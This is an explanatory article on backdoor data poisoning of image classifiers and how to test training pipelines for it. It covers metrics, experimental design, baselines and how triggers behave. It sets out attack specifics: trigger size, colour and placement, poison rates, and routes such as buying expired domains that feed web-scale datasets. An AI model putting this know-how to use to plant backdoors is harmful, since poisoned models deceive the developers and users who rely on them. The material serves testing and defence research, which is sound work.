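# Backdoor data poisoning of image classifiers: how to measure it, and how architecture, trigger and regularisation change it

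## What backdoor poisoning is

Backdoor data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters a small part of the training set so that the trained model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a model trained on unaltered data.

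An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list ("rose" or "tulip", "stop sign" or "speed limit"). Most are neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. A developer trains one on a set of labelled images (the training set) by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's answers and the labels. Truong, Jones and colleagues note in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) that developers usually pretrain a model on a large public dataset and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. An attacker who can alter the public dataset therefore doesn't need access to the company that ends up using the model.

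The attack dates from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a malicious contractor who trains a network for a customer or publishes a pretrained one. They showed that such a network could pass the customer's accuracy check and still classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training process. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%.

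### One case, with a black square

One set-up in Truong and colleagues uses photographs of flowers: 710 of daisies, 980 of dandelions, 734 of roses, 675 of sunflowers and 904 of tulips. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to answer "rose", which makes rose the target class. The attacker copies 73 pictures of other flowers (on average about 16 daisies, 22 dandelions, 15 sunflowers and 20 tulips), pastes a black square near the top left corner of each copy, and labels all of them "rose". The square is 22 pixels wide and the image 224, so the square covers about 1% of the picture. The 73 copies then replace 73 real roses, so the amount of poison is a tenth when measured against the target class and 1.8% when measured against the whole dataset.

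The untouched originals stay in their own classes (the source classes), so the data contain the same sunflower twice, once plain with the label "sunflower" and once with a black square and the label "rose". The two pictures differ only in the square, so a network that fits both labels has to give weight to it. The same applies to the daisies, dandelions and tulips. Later, when the model is in use, the attacker adds a black square to a picture of a tulip and the model classifies it as "rose".

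Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, none of them truly of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, Truong and colleagues reported in 2020 a success rate of 75% with the black square and an accuracy of 88% on clean validation images, both averaged over the five possible target classes. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class:

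$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ is easy to overlook. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula without it, whereas Truong and colleagues excluded target-class images from the test to measure the attacker's ability to change a prediction. Roses, the target class, make up 18% of the flower pictures. A clean model that ignored the square and classified every flower correctly would score 18% if the test included roses and zero if it did not. A success rate of 75% without roses would rise to about 80% with them, provided that the model still recognised the triggered roses as roses. The distortion shrinks as the number of classes grows, but with only a few classes it is large enough to spoil a comparison between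 two published figures.

The flower example is dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images carry a false label. Anyone looking through the images labelled "rose" can spot a sunflower, and Dao, Doan and Wong identify this mismatch as the weak point of the existing attacks that use physical objects as triggers. In clean-label poisoning, the altered images keep their true label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this as a realistic case for supervised learning, since an attacker can often supply examples that someone else then labels. Clean-label poisoning is also harder to carry out. A network is unlikely to learn a black square added to a correctly labelled rose, because it can already predict the label from the petals, so clean-label attacks generally change the image in further ways. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*,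 re-created four attacks that their inventors had presented as clean-label and found that the methods often left easily visible distortions, in one case making a picture of a cat unrecognisable.

### Why one network can learn both tasks

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write training on a poisoned dataset as the minimisation of a single sum:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j\big) \right]$$

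Here $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are clean images with their labels, and the $m$ pairs $(\hat{x}_j, \hat{y}_j)$ are triggered images with the labels the attacker gave them. Usually $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Ordinary training is enough to put the backdoor in, because the developer minimises the loss over the whole training set, which includes the attacker's images.

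The two sums conflict little, because no picture needs two different answers. Clean flowers have no black square in the corner, so changing the weights to tie the square to "rose" barely raises the first sum and lowers the second. Gu and colleagues illustrated this with two hypothetical networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the classifier when the detector fires. The attacker cannot add a second network to the victim's design, so the open question was whether one network of the usual design had the capacity for both jobs.

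Networks trained on handwritten digits had plenty of spare capacity for a backdoor. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger, in a corner that was dark in every clean image, and tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a target digit. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits were not given the attacker's label. The first layer of the backdoored digit networks contained filters that only recognised the trigger. Their traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. But groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as before. This comes close to the imagined second network, built during training from spare capacity in the first.

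Abad and colleagues point out that the backdoor is harder to embed when only a small share of images is poisoned, but that poisoning a large share can damage performance on the original task. In the digit experiments, too, error on clean images grew with the share of triggered images. A trigger that resembles something in the clean images would also make the two sums conflict, which is one reason the choice of pattern matters so much.

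Theory partly explains why the attack is easy. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that in overparameterised linear models, which have more adjustable parameters than the data can determine, a randomly chosen direction will serve as a trigger with high probability. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that a single poisoned sample can be enough for linear models and two-layer networks. Neither result covers the deep networks that people deploy or predicts how many poisoned images an attack on a given classifier needs.

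### How it differs from other attacks

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly after training so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. An adversarial patch does the same with a sticker. In both cases the training data are untouched and the attacker exploits a weakness that the model already has. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a poisoner introduces the fault. Someone who wants to fool an honestly trained network with stickers on a stop sign has to search for a pattern that the network misreads, while a poisoner can choose almost any pattern in advance. In *BadNets*, the backdoored network labelled a real stop sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence when the sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. A defence against adversarial examples would probably not stop backdoors, since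 classifiers are supposed to learn to treat some features of an image as decisive.

Other poisoning attacks are meant to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. Its simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker adds training examples with wrong labels and no trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoor poisoning on small greyscale images of digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoor poisoning succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered images, while clean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points on the clothing. One of the models, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), had the best clean accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 100% on the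 digits, so the vulnerability is not limited to deep networks.

In triggerless poisoning, the attacker picks one photograph and poisons the training set so that the model will misclassify that photograph, unaltered. Schwarzschild and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor attack, in which the attacker has to alter both the training data and the image to be misclassified, but can use any image that carries the trigger. They add that the literature restricts triggerless attacks to a single photograph by convention, since an attack could in principle target a collection. With a single target, each attack either succeeds or fails, so the success rate is an average over many attacks and is not comparable with the share of triggered images that one backdoored model misclassifies.

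An attacker can also produce the same behaviour without touching the data. Abad and colleagues list poisoned training code and direct changes to a model's weights, and Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that alter a published model file or flip single bits in the memory of the machine running it. Inspecting the training images will not reveal these attacks. In *BadNets*, the attackers could change anything about the training, but they mainly poisoned the training set.

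### Who could do it

Abad and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a small portion of the training data and its labels but knows nothing about the model or the training algorithm. Contributors to crowdsourced datasets fit that description, as does anyone whose pictures a web scraper collects. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of Open Images, which has about 9 million samples from a wide range of sources, many of them unknown, and observe that careful vetting is often infeasible at that scale. Chen and colleagues consider an insider, a single member of a company's data-collection team.

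Outsiders can poison many large datasets because these are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each address points to an image on someone else's server. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how someone could take control of a modest fraction of such a dataset by buying expired domains. The paper also examined whether anyone was already doing this, and concluded that nobody was at the time.

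No backdoor attack through poisoned data on a production image classifier seems to have come to light since. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, gives two examples of real-world susceptibility, with light reflections and everyday objects as triggers, but both are researchers' demonstrations. People do attack finished models, however. NIST reports that the face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. An attacker who might succeed with a mask has little reason to poison a dataset months ahead. INSS (2026), a primer on data poisoning from an Israeli security research institute, adds that an attack with a 95% success rate in the laboratory can still fail in practice if the backdoor does not survive model updates or never influences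 a decision that matters.

Still, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because a company with a backdoored classifier has no particular reason to look for a backdoor. The classifier performs normally on the company's validation data, typically within 1% of an unpoisoned one, according to INSS.

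## Designing a test

To test a training pipeline, the tester poisons a dataset as an attacker would, trains on it as the pipeline normally would, and measures clean accuracy and attack success rate. Both numbers also depend on details that have little to do with the pipeline, such as which images happen to be in the test set, so most of the design work goes into controlling those details. Truong and colleagues (2020) controlled many of them, but they did not measure a baseline and repeated some experiments too few times.

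### Splitting the data

Truong and colleagues used two datasets. Flowers has 4,242 photographs in five classes, and CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They tested ResNet-50, NasNet (whose layout was found by automated search) and NasNet-Mobile, a smaller version of NasNet. All three networks started from public weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers treated those weights as clean and poisoned only the data used for further training.

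Every run began with a fresh random split into three parts.

| Part | Share | Flowers images | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 76% | about 3,220 | a public dataset that an attacker has altered |
| Trusted data | 19% | about 810 | the developer's own smaller dataset |
| Attack test | 5% | about 210 | images the attacker shows to the finished model, all with the trigger |

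The researchers used a fifth of each of the first two parts for validation. That left about 61% of the images for the first round of training, which lowers accuracy somewhat, so they checked separately that their networks matched published results when trained on all the images. The trusted part is for retraining the model after the attack. A tester who doesn't retrain could use those images for the attack test, which needs them.

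The split also reduces the number of poisoned images used in training. The 73 false roses in the earlier example are a tenth of 734 roses, and the class counts that include those 734 add up to about 4,000 images, nearly the whole dataset. A network trained on 61% of the images would therefore probably have been trained on about 45 false roses. The percentages stay the same, but an estimate of how many images an attacker needs should include only those used in training.

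Training stopped once validation accuracy had gone five epochs without improving (an epoch is one pass through the training images). On average, ResNet-50 trained for 14.6 epochs, NasNet for 17.35 and NasNet-Mobile for 26.5, so the networks saw each poisoned picture a different number of times. A fixed number of epochs would remove that difference but would stop some networks too early or too late. Early stopping seems right for measuring a pipeline as people would use it, since developers do stop early, but less so for isolating the effect of the architecture.

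### Placing the poison

In this design the poisoned images replace images of the target class. If the tester added them without removing any, the network would see more pictures labelled "rose" and might answer "rose" more often, with or without a black square. Some of the measured success would then come from the changed class sizes. In their 2023 experiments, Abad and colleagues instead replaced each clean original with its poisoned version. This keeps the dataset the same size but moves each falsely labelled image from its own class to the target class. At their highest poisoning rate, 2% of the dataset, a target class that was one of ten equal classes would grow by about a fifth.

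Replacing target-class images also has drawbacks. At a target-class poison rate of 10%, the network has 10% fewer real roses to learn from. Replacement also assumes that the attacker can remove other people's images, which someone who only uploads pictures cannot do.

The second control keeps the untouched originals in their own classes. Without them, the sunflower class would shrink whenever the attacker used a sunflower image to make a poisoned one. The matched pairs of plain and triggered sunflowers probably also make the backdoor easier to learn, so the design somewhat favours the attacker.

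The third control is to keep the trigger off target-class images in both the training data and the attack test. In the test, these images would inflate the success rate. In the training data, Truong and colleagues left real roses untouched because preliminary runs had given a higher success rate that way. Other researchers do not all use the same convention for the test. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts only images from outside the target class, while *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) defines the rate over all images with the trigger.

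### What a clean model scores

A model that nobody has poisoned also gives the target label to some triggered images, because it makes mistakes. Suppose that it ignores the trigger, that its error rate is $e$, and that its errors fall evenly on the wrong classes. With $k$ classes, the expected "success" of an attack that never took place is

$$b = \frac{e}{k-1}$$

ResNet-50 classified about 88% of clean flowers correctly. If the 12% error is spread evenly over four wrong classes, $b = 0.12/4 = 3\%$, which is small compared with a success rate of 75%. But the lowest success rate in the main Flowers comparison was 6%, for a network with an error of 13%, and about half of that could be ordinary error. Most of the success rates left after retraining on clean data are in the same low range. Truong and colleagues don't report how a clean model scores on triggered images, so readers can't tell how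 much of these low success rates is due to a backdoor.

The formula gives only a first estimate. Real errors are uneven (a network may confuse roses with tulips far more often than with daisies), and the trigger can change a clean model's predictions by covering part of the flower or by resembling something in the target class. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which a clean CIFAR-10 classifier assigned the target label to 0.52% of images with an ordinary patch trigger, but to 74.82% of images with a pattern designed to make clean networks predict that label. A tester who didn't measure this baseline would have wrongly attributed the 74.82% to poisoning.

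A ruined model can also show a high attack success rate without having a backdoor. In 2025 Abad and colleagues applied NAD, a defence that retrains a suspect model, to networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. With no poison in the data, accuracy after the defence averaged 0.1%, which is chance level, and the attack success rate averaged 50%. The collapsed networks probably gave nearly every image the same label, which in some runs happened to be the target.

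The baseline therefore has to be measured. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, recommend measuring it on a never-poisoned twin, a second model trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), but with every poisoned image replaced by its unmodified original. Their acceptable CIFAR-10 twins had attack success rates between 0.6% and 4.5%. The twin's training data must contain no poisoned images at all. BackdoorBench, the public benchmark they used, does not accept a poison rate of zero, so they set it to ten images out of 50,000. With a trigger blended over the whole picture, those ten images were enough to raise the success rate to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for models trained without the trigger.

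A twin also exposes faults in the training recipe. BackdoorBench trains its models for 100 epochs, but for three of its sixteen attacks the settings file schedules the first drop in the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) for epoch 100, so the rate never falls. Models trained this way are less accurate before any defence is applied. Defences based on further training then raise their accuracy, and anyone comparing accuracy before and after would conclude that the defence is harmless or even improves the model. When Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules, the average change in accuracy from such defences on never-poisoned twins of one of the three attacks went from an apparent gain of 1.84 percentage points to a loss of 0.78. Of 48 defence papers that they read in full, two relied mainly on these faulty cases to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

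### Repeating the run

ResNet-50 with the black square on Flowers appears in three experiments by Truong and colleagues, with three success rates.

| Experiment | Success rate | Runs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of triggers and networks | 75% | apparently five, one for each target class |
| Comparison of source classes | 72% | not stated, nor is the target class |
| Comparison of regularisers (the runs without one) | 82% | 50, ten for each target class |

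According to the published description, all three experiments used the same settings: many-to-one poisoning, a target-class poison rate of 10%, and an opaque square. For the 82%, the researchers also report a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 32 images and the Adam optimiser (a common method of adjusting the weights). They don't report these values for the other two experiments, so it is unknown whether they differed. The experiment behind the 75% had 180 runs. Four triggers, three networks and fifteen target classes (five in Flowers, ten in CIFAR-10) make 180 combinations, which works out to one run per combination.

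The gap between 75% and 82% could be due to chance. If single runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a plausible guess, an average of five would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the two figures would be compatible. The first two experiments also share five other combinations of network, dataset and trigger, and their figures for these differ by 2 to 10 points. The second experiment's figure is higher in all five, which may reflect some difference in settings or target class, but five pairs are too few to tell. Either way, a gap of less than about ten points between two figures from these small experiments is weak evidence that one network or trigger is worse than another.

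Part of the scatter comes from the test images. The attack test for Flowers has about 170 photographs once the target class is out. At a true success rate of 75%, sampling alone gives one run a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{170}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

For the CIFAR-10 test, which has about 2,250 images, the same calculation gives an error of 0.9 points. More test images would reduce this error but not the variation between trained models.

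A single figure for each setting hides that variation. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) gives one success rate per setting for attacks on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a simple patch reached 100% with either 5% or 0.3% of the training images poisoned. Adap-Patch, an attack meant to keep poisoned images from standing out inside the network, reached 92.2% with 0.3% poisoned but only 30.1% with 5%. Poisoning more images normally makes an attack stronger, so chance in training may explain part of the difference, but single figures can't show how much. A reader who saw only one of Adap-Patch's two rates would think the attack was either reliable or a failure.

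A tester can't know in advance how much the results will vary, so it makes sense to start with about five complete runs and add more if the results disagree. Xu and colleagues count a repetition only if it repeats the whole process, with new poisoning, a new twin and a new application of any defence. Testing one trained model five times would miss most of the variation. When results vary widely, the lowest and highest values are more useful to a developer than the mean, because the developer will deploy a single model.

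### How far test conditions move the result

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues examined how much published attack success rates depended on the test conditions. They rebuilt four attacks in settings close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials for each. Two are clean-label backdoor attacks, and the other two, feature collision and convex polytope, are triggerless.

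| Attack | Original conditions | Augmentation, normalisation and SGD | ResNet-18 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% |
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The middle column represents ordinary good practice: random flips and crops of the training images (augmentation), rescaled pixel values (normalisation) and SGD, the most common optimiser for such networks. None of the original conditions included the flips and crops. For convex polytope, the paper's main text gives 19% and its appendix gives 12%, but the drop is steep either way. The victim network mattered just as much for two of the attacks and hardly at all for the other two.

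Stating the poison as a percentage did not make tests comparable either. With 1% of the images poisoned, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 6% of trials when the dataset had 500 images (5 poisoned) and in 92% when it had 50,000 (500 poisoned). Over the same increase in dataset size, the success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%. The choice of classes had a smaller effect than the researchers suggest when they call success "highly dependent" on it. On the class pairs from the original papers, the success rates of the two triggerless attacks were only 12 and 5 percentage points lower than on random pairs, and the 5-point difference is within measurement error.

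They then proposed a benchmark with common rules. Fixed random seeds give every attack the same images, and an attack may change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 there are two tasks. In one, the network trains from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. In the other, a network pretrained on different data keeps its earlier layers fixed and learns a new final layer from 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the network trained from scratch, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 2.7%. The ranking of the attacks also differed between the two tasks.

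These numbers don't mean that backdoors are harmless, because the benchmark covers attacks that keep the true labels and make small changes. A backdoor that uses a false label and a visible square is far easier to learn. The benchmark also measures success as a share of trained models, not of images, so its rates can't be compared with those of Truong and colleagues. Its results are sensitive to the set-up, and so are those of newer attacks. In the 2026 experiments of Tajalli and colleagues, a trigger that coarsens the colours of the image, with 0.3% of images poisoned, had a success rate of 88% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on Imagenette, a small set of higher-resolution photographs.

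### What evaluations of defences leave out

*The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, is the most thorough check of current practice. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 20% of the defences were tested on ImageNet-1K. According to the review's conclusion, 73% were tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale digits. The introduction omits the "only", which may be more accurate, since most of the papers used three datasets. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Clean accuracy, which any meaningful result must include, appeared in about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences.

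Many papers also left out the attack success rate without the defence, which is needed to judge whether the defence had any effect. In the review's own set of more than 3,000 experiments, the clean-label attack Narcissus had a success rate of 47% to 84% on CIFAR-100 with no defence, but less than 2% on ImageNet-1K. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore appear to work very well against Narcissus on ImageNet-1K.

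Leaving out clean accuracy can mislead just as badly. On CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD held attack success to about 0.1% or less when no more than 1% of the images were poisoned, but accuracy was only about 3%. Undefended networks in the no-attack runs scored between 72% and 91%. Accuracy was equally low when AIBD ran on unpoisoned data, so the defence itself caused the drop. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what several of them could do after tuning. The result is therefore more useful for judging a defence run with default settings than for deciding which defence is best.

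They also repeated one test ten times for each defence, with a patch trigger on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them, so a ranking based on single runs at that poison rate would depend largely on chance.

### What a report must state

- The network, its starting weights, the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, augmentation and stopping rule.
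- The dataset and the number of images in each part of the split.
- The trigger, with its size, position and transparency.
- The number of poisoned images that reached the network, with both poison rates, the source classes, and whether these images replaced others or came on top of them.
- The target class or classes, and whether the attack test includes images that truly belong to them.
- Clean accuracy and attack success rate, for the poisoned model and for a never-poisoned twin.
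- The number of complete runs, with the mean, the standard deviation and the extremes.
- For a defence, the attack success rate without it, its effect on a clean model, and its running time.

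## Choosing the triggers to test with

A training pipeline's attack success rate depends on the trigger, so a test with only one trigger can misjudge how vulnerable the pipeline is. On Flowers, Truong and colleagues measured an average success rate across three networks of about 58% with a black square and 19% with a sine wave spread over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the sine wave was the strongest of their four triggers.

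### Adding a trigger to an image

Most triggers are a pattern $r$ that the attacker mixes into an image $x$. A mask $m$ determines where the pattern goes. Truong and colleagues set the mask to 1 where the image stays untouched, so the pattern appears where the mask is 0. With transparency $\alpha$, the triggered image is

$$T(x) = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \big[(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\, r\big]$$

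where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. At $\alpha = 1$ the pattern replaces the pixels under it, and at $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. (The name is confusing, because a higher "transparency" makes the trigger more opaque.) If a pixel has a brightness of 200 and the pattern is black, a transparency of 0.2 darkens the pixel to 160.

Truong and colleagues tested four patterns:

- A black square, 22 pixels wide, always in the same place.
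- The same kind of square at a random place in each image.
- A horizontal sine wave over the whole image, with the value $0.4\sin(0.05\pi j)$ at pixel position $j$. It repeats every 40 pixels.
- A low-variance pattern, also over the whole image. Principal component analysis breaks a set of images down into component patterns and ranks them by how much the images vary along each. This trigger uses components along which the images hardly vary, so clean pictures should contain little that resembles it.

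The fixed square doesn't fit in a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide, because it starts 22 pixels from the edge and would end at pixel 44. Truong and colleagues don't mention resizing the images, but they probably enlarged them to 224 pixels first, since the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. In that case the square covered 1% of the picture, as on Flowers, and was about 3 pixels wide at the original size. If they instead pasted it into the small image and cut off the overhang, a block 10 pixels wide remained in the opposite corner and covered almost 10% of the picture. Resizing would also affect the sine wave. An enlarged image fits more than five full waves, while a 32-pixel image fits less than one, which looks like a broad band of shading.

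A trigger's size in pixels is of little use without the width of the image when the trigger is added. *PSBD* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned training images, scales the patch with the image, using 3 by 3 pixels on 32-pixel images and 6 by 6 on 64-pixel ones.

### Why the order changes between datasets

The sine wave averaged about 77% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on Flowers. Each Flowers average comes from fifteen runs and each CIFAR-10 average from thirty, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The two datasets differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show what caused the difference, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

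One possible explanation is the number of poisoned images. At a target-class poison rate of 10%, each network trained on about 45 poisoned images for Flowers but about 305 for CIFAR-10. A faint pattern spread over a whole photograph may take more examples to learn than a black square does, and the results on other image-wide triggers, discussed below, fit this well. The extra examples would explain why the wave did so much better on CIFAR-10, but not why the square fell behind, since the square had them too.

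Texture could also matter, because photographs of flowers are full of petals, leaves and shadows that vary in brightness over a few dozen pixels, much as the wave does. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged sevenfold is blurry, so a regular wave added after the enlargement would stand out. The third possibility is that the unexplained handling of the 22-pixel square left a quite different trigger on the small images.

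A tester could easily separate the first two. Training on CIFAR-10 with only 45 poisoned images would show how much the count matters, and shrinking the flower photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again would remove their fine texture. Until someone runs these tests, it is safest to measure the ranking of triggers separately on each dataset.

Abad and colleagues (2023) misread Truong and colleagues' results when they left blended overlays out of their main experiments on the grounds that the square was the most effective trigger. That was true on Flowers, but Abad and colleagues used CIFAR-10, where the wave had done better.

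### Size, position and colour

Among tests of plain squares, however, the 2023 experiments by Abad and colleagues are the most thorough available. They made the sides of the square 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, placed it in each corner or in the middle, and coloured it black, white or a randomly chosen green. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 five times in each setting. They report 11,120 backdoored models in total, including those for two subtler attacks. That total seems to include 1,200 models with a green square on MNIST, which they say they skipped because the digits have no colour. The true number is probably 9,920.

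All the networks started from public pretrained weights, and in three of them the researchers trained little besides the final layer. Those three had to recognise the trigger mostly with features they already had. The researchers' success rate counts images that already belong to the target class, so an accurate network that ignored the trigger would score about 10% on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. Reported success of "around 10%" on the first two datasets, or around 0% on the third, most likely means there is no backdoor.

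Attack success jumped suddenly as the trigger grew. With a black square in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of the data poisoned, success on ResNet-152 rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square grew from 6% to 8% of the image width. On MNIST, success on AlexNet stayed at about 10% with the two smaller squares and reached up to 80% with the largest. Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size matters more than the poison rate. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the area of the square and the number of poisoned images both quadrupled over the ranges they tested.

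The jump between 6% and 8% is not a general threshold, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, report 96% success for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on images 256 pixels wide, about 1% of the width. They poisoned 10% of the training images, at least five times as many as Abad and colleagues, and don't describe keeping any layers fixed. The size at which a patch starts to work probably depends on both how many images are poisoned and whether layers are kept fixed.

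Most tests use triggers well above the size at which the jump occurs. The square on Flowers measures 9.8% of the image width, the patches in *PSBD* 9.4%, and the 3-pixel white square in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* 10.7% of a 28-pixel digit. All are larger than the largest square in the 2023 experiments. A pipeline that appears highly vulnerable to such a patch might resist one half as wide.

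Enlarging the trigger further may not help the attacker. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried triggers of 7 by 7 pixels on CIFAR-10. The plain patch's success rate rose from 97% to 99%, but the rates for the other two triggers they enlarged fell slightly, and clean accuracy dropped by 5 to 13 percentage points. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which studies networks that group pictures without labels, found a patch of 50 by 50 pixels more damaging than one of 60 by 60. The paper's explanation is that an oversized patch hides too much of the picture to serve as a compact shortcut.

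The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the corners were equally good and the middle was worse, until the square reached 8% and position stopped mattering. On TinyImageNet, the backdoor worked in the middle, but success in the corners was mostly around 0%. Abad and colleagues suggest that the objects in TinyImageNet are not centred, unlike those in the other two datasets. This would explain why the middle worked, but it is less clear why the corners failed. Cropping the edges of each image during preprocessing would also make corner triggers fail, so a tester who gets this result should look at the images exactly as the network receives them.

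Colour mattered mainly when it matched what was already in the picture. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images had little effect, because the corners are already black and the trigger gives the network nothing to learn, while white squares worked. Other results have no such obvious explanation. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, attack success on GoogLeNet rose from about 10% to almost 90% when a small square was white instead of black. Green worked best on TinyImageNet, where a large green square was the only one to have much success in the corners, at up to 40%.

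*BadDet+* (2026), a study of attacks on object detectors (networks that locate and name the objects in a picture), found that the trigger's colour had almost no effect. Its triggers were blue, green, red, yellow or multi-coloured squares. The result is compatible with the MNIST finding, because none of these colours is likely to blend into an ordinary photograph as black blends into the background in MNIST. For a test, it is enough to pick a colour that is rare where the trigger is placed.

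With clean-label attacks, the details of the patch can matter far more. Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped the patch images of the two clean-label backdoor attacks they had rebuilt. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell by 8 percentage points, while the other attack's fell from 86% to 2%. Someone who re-created the second attack with a different small patch could have wrongly concluded that it doesn't work.

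### Triggers that are not small patches

Abad and colleagues also tested two triggers that people can hardly see. WaNet bends the whole image slightly, and SSBA adds a faint sample-specific pattern, meaning one that differs for every image. With 2% of the data poisoned, the best result was 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for a patch. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%, which is hardly more than a network that ignored the trigger would score on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues doubt that an attacker with access to little data could use either trigger.

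WaNet does much better in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024), which reports 90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for a patch and 98% for a sine wave. One likely reason for the higher WaNet figure is that those models had 10% of their training data poisoned. Another is that the 2023 experiments used frozen layers, and pretraining on ordinary photographs does not teach a network features that respond to slight bending. The low figure is therefore useful to a developer who trains only the last layer on small datasets, but misleading for one who trains the whole network on scraped images.

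The poisoning rates researchers choose suggest the same ranking. In *BaDExpert* (2023), a defence paper, poisoning 0.3% of CIFAR-10 is enough for a patch or a blended picture. The paper uses 2% for the sine wave and a sample-specific trigger, which it says is to make them succeed often enough to be worth defending against, and 5% for WaNet. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) reports that SSBA succeeded on only 43% of CIFAR-100 images with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

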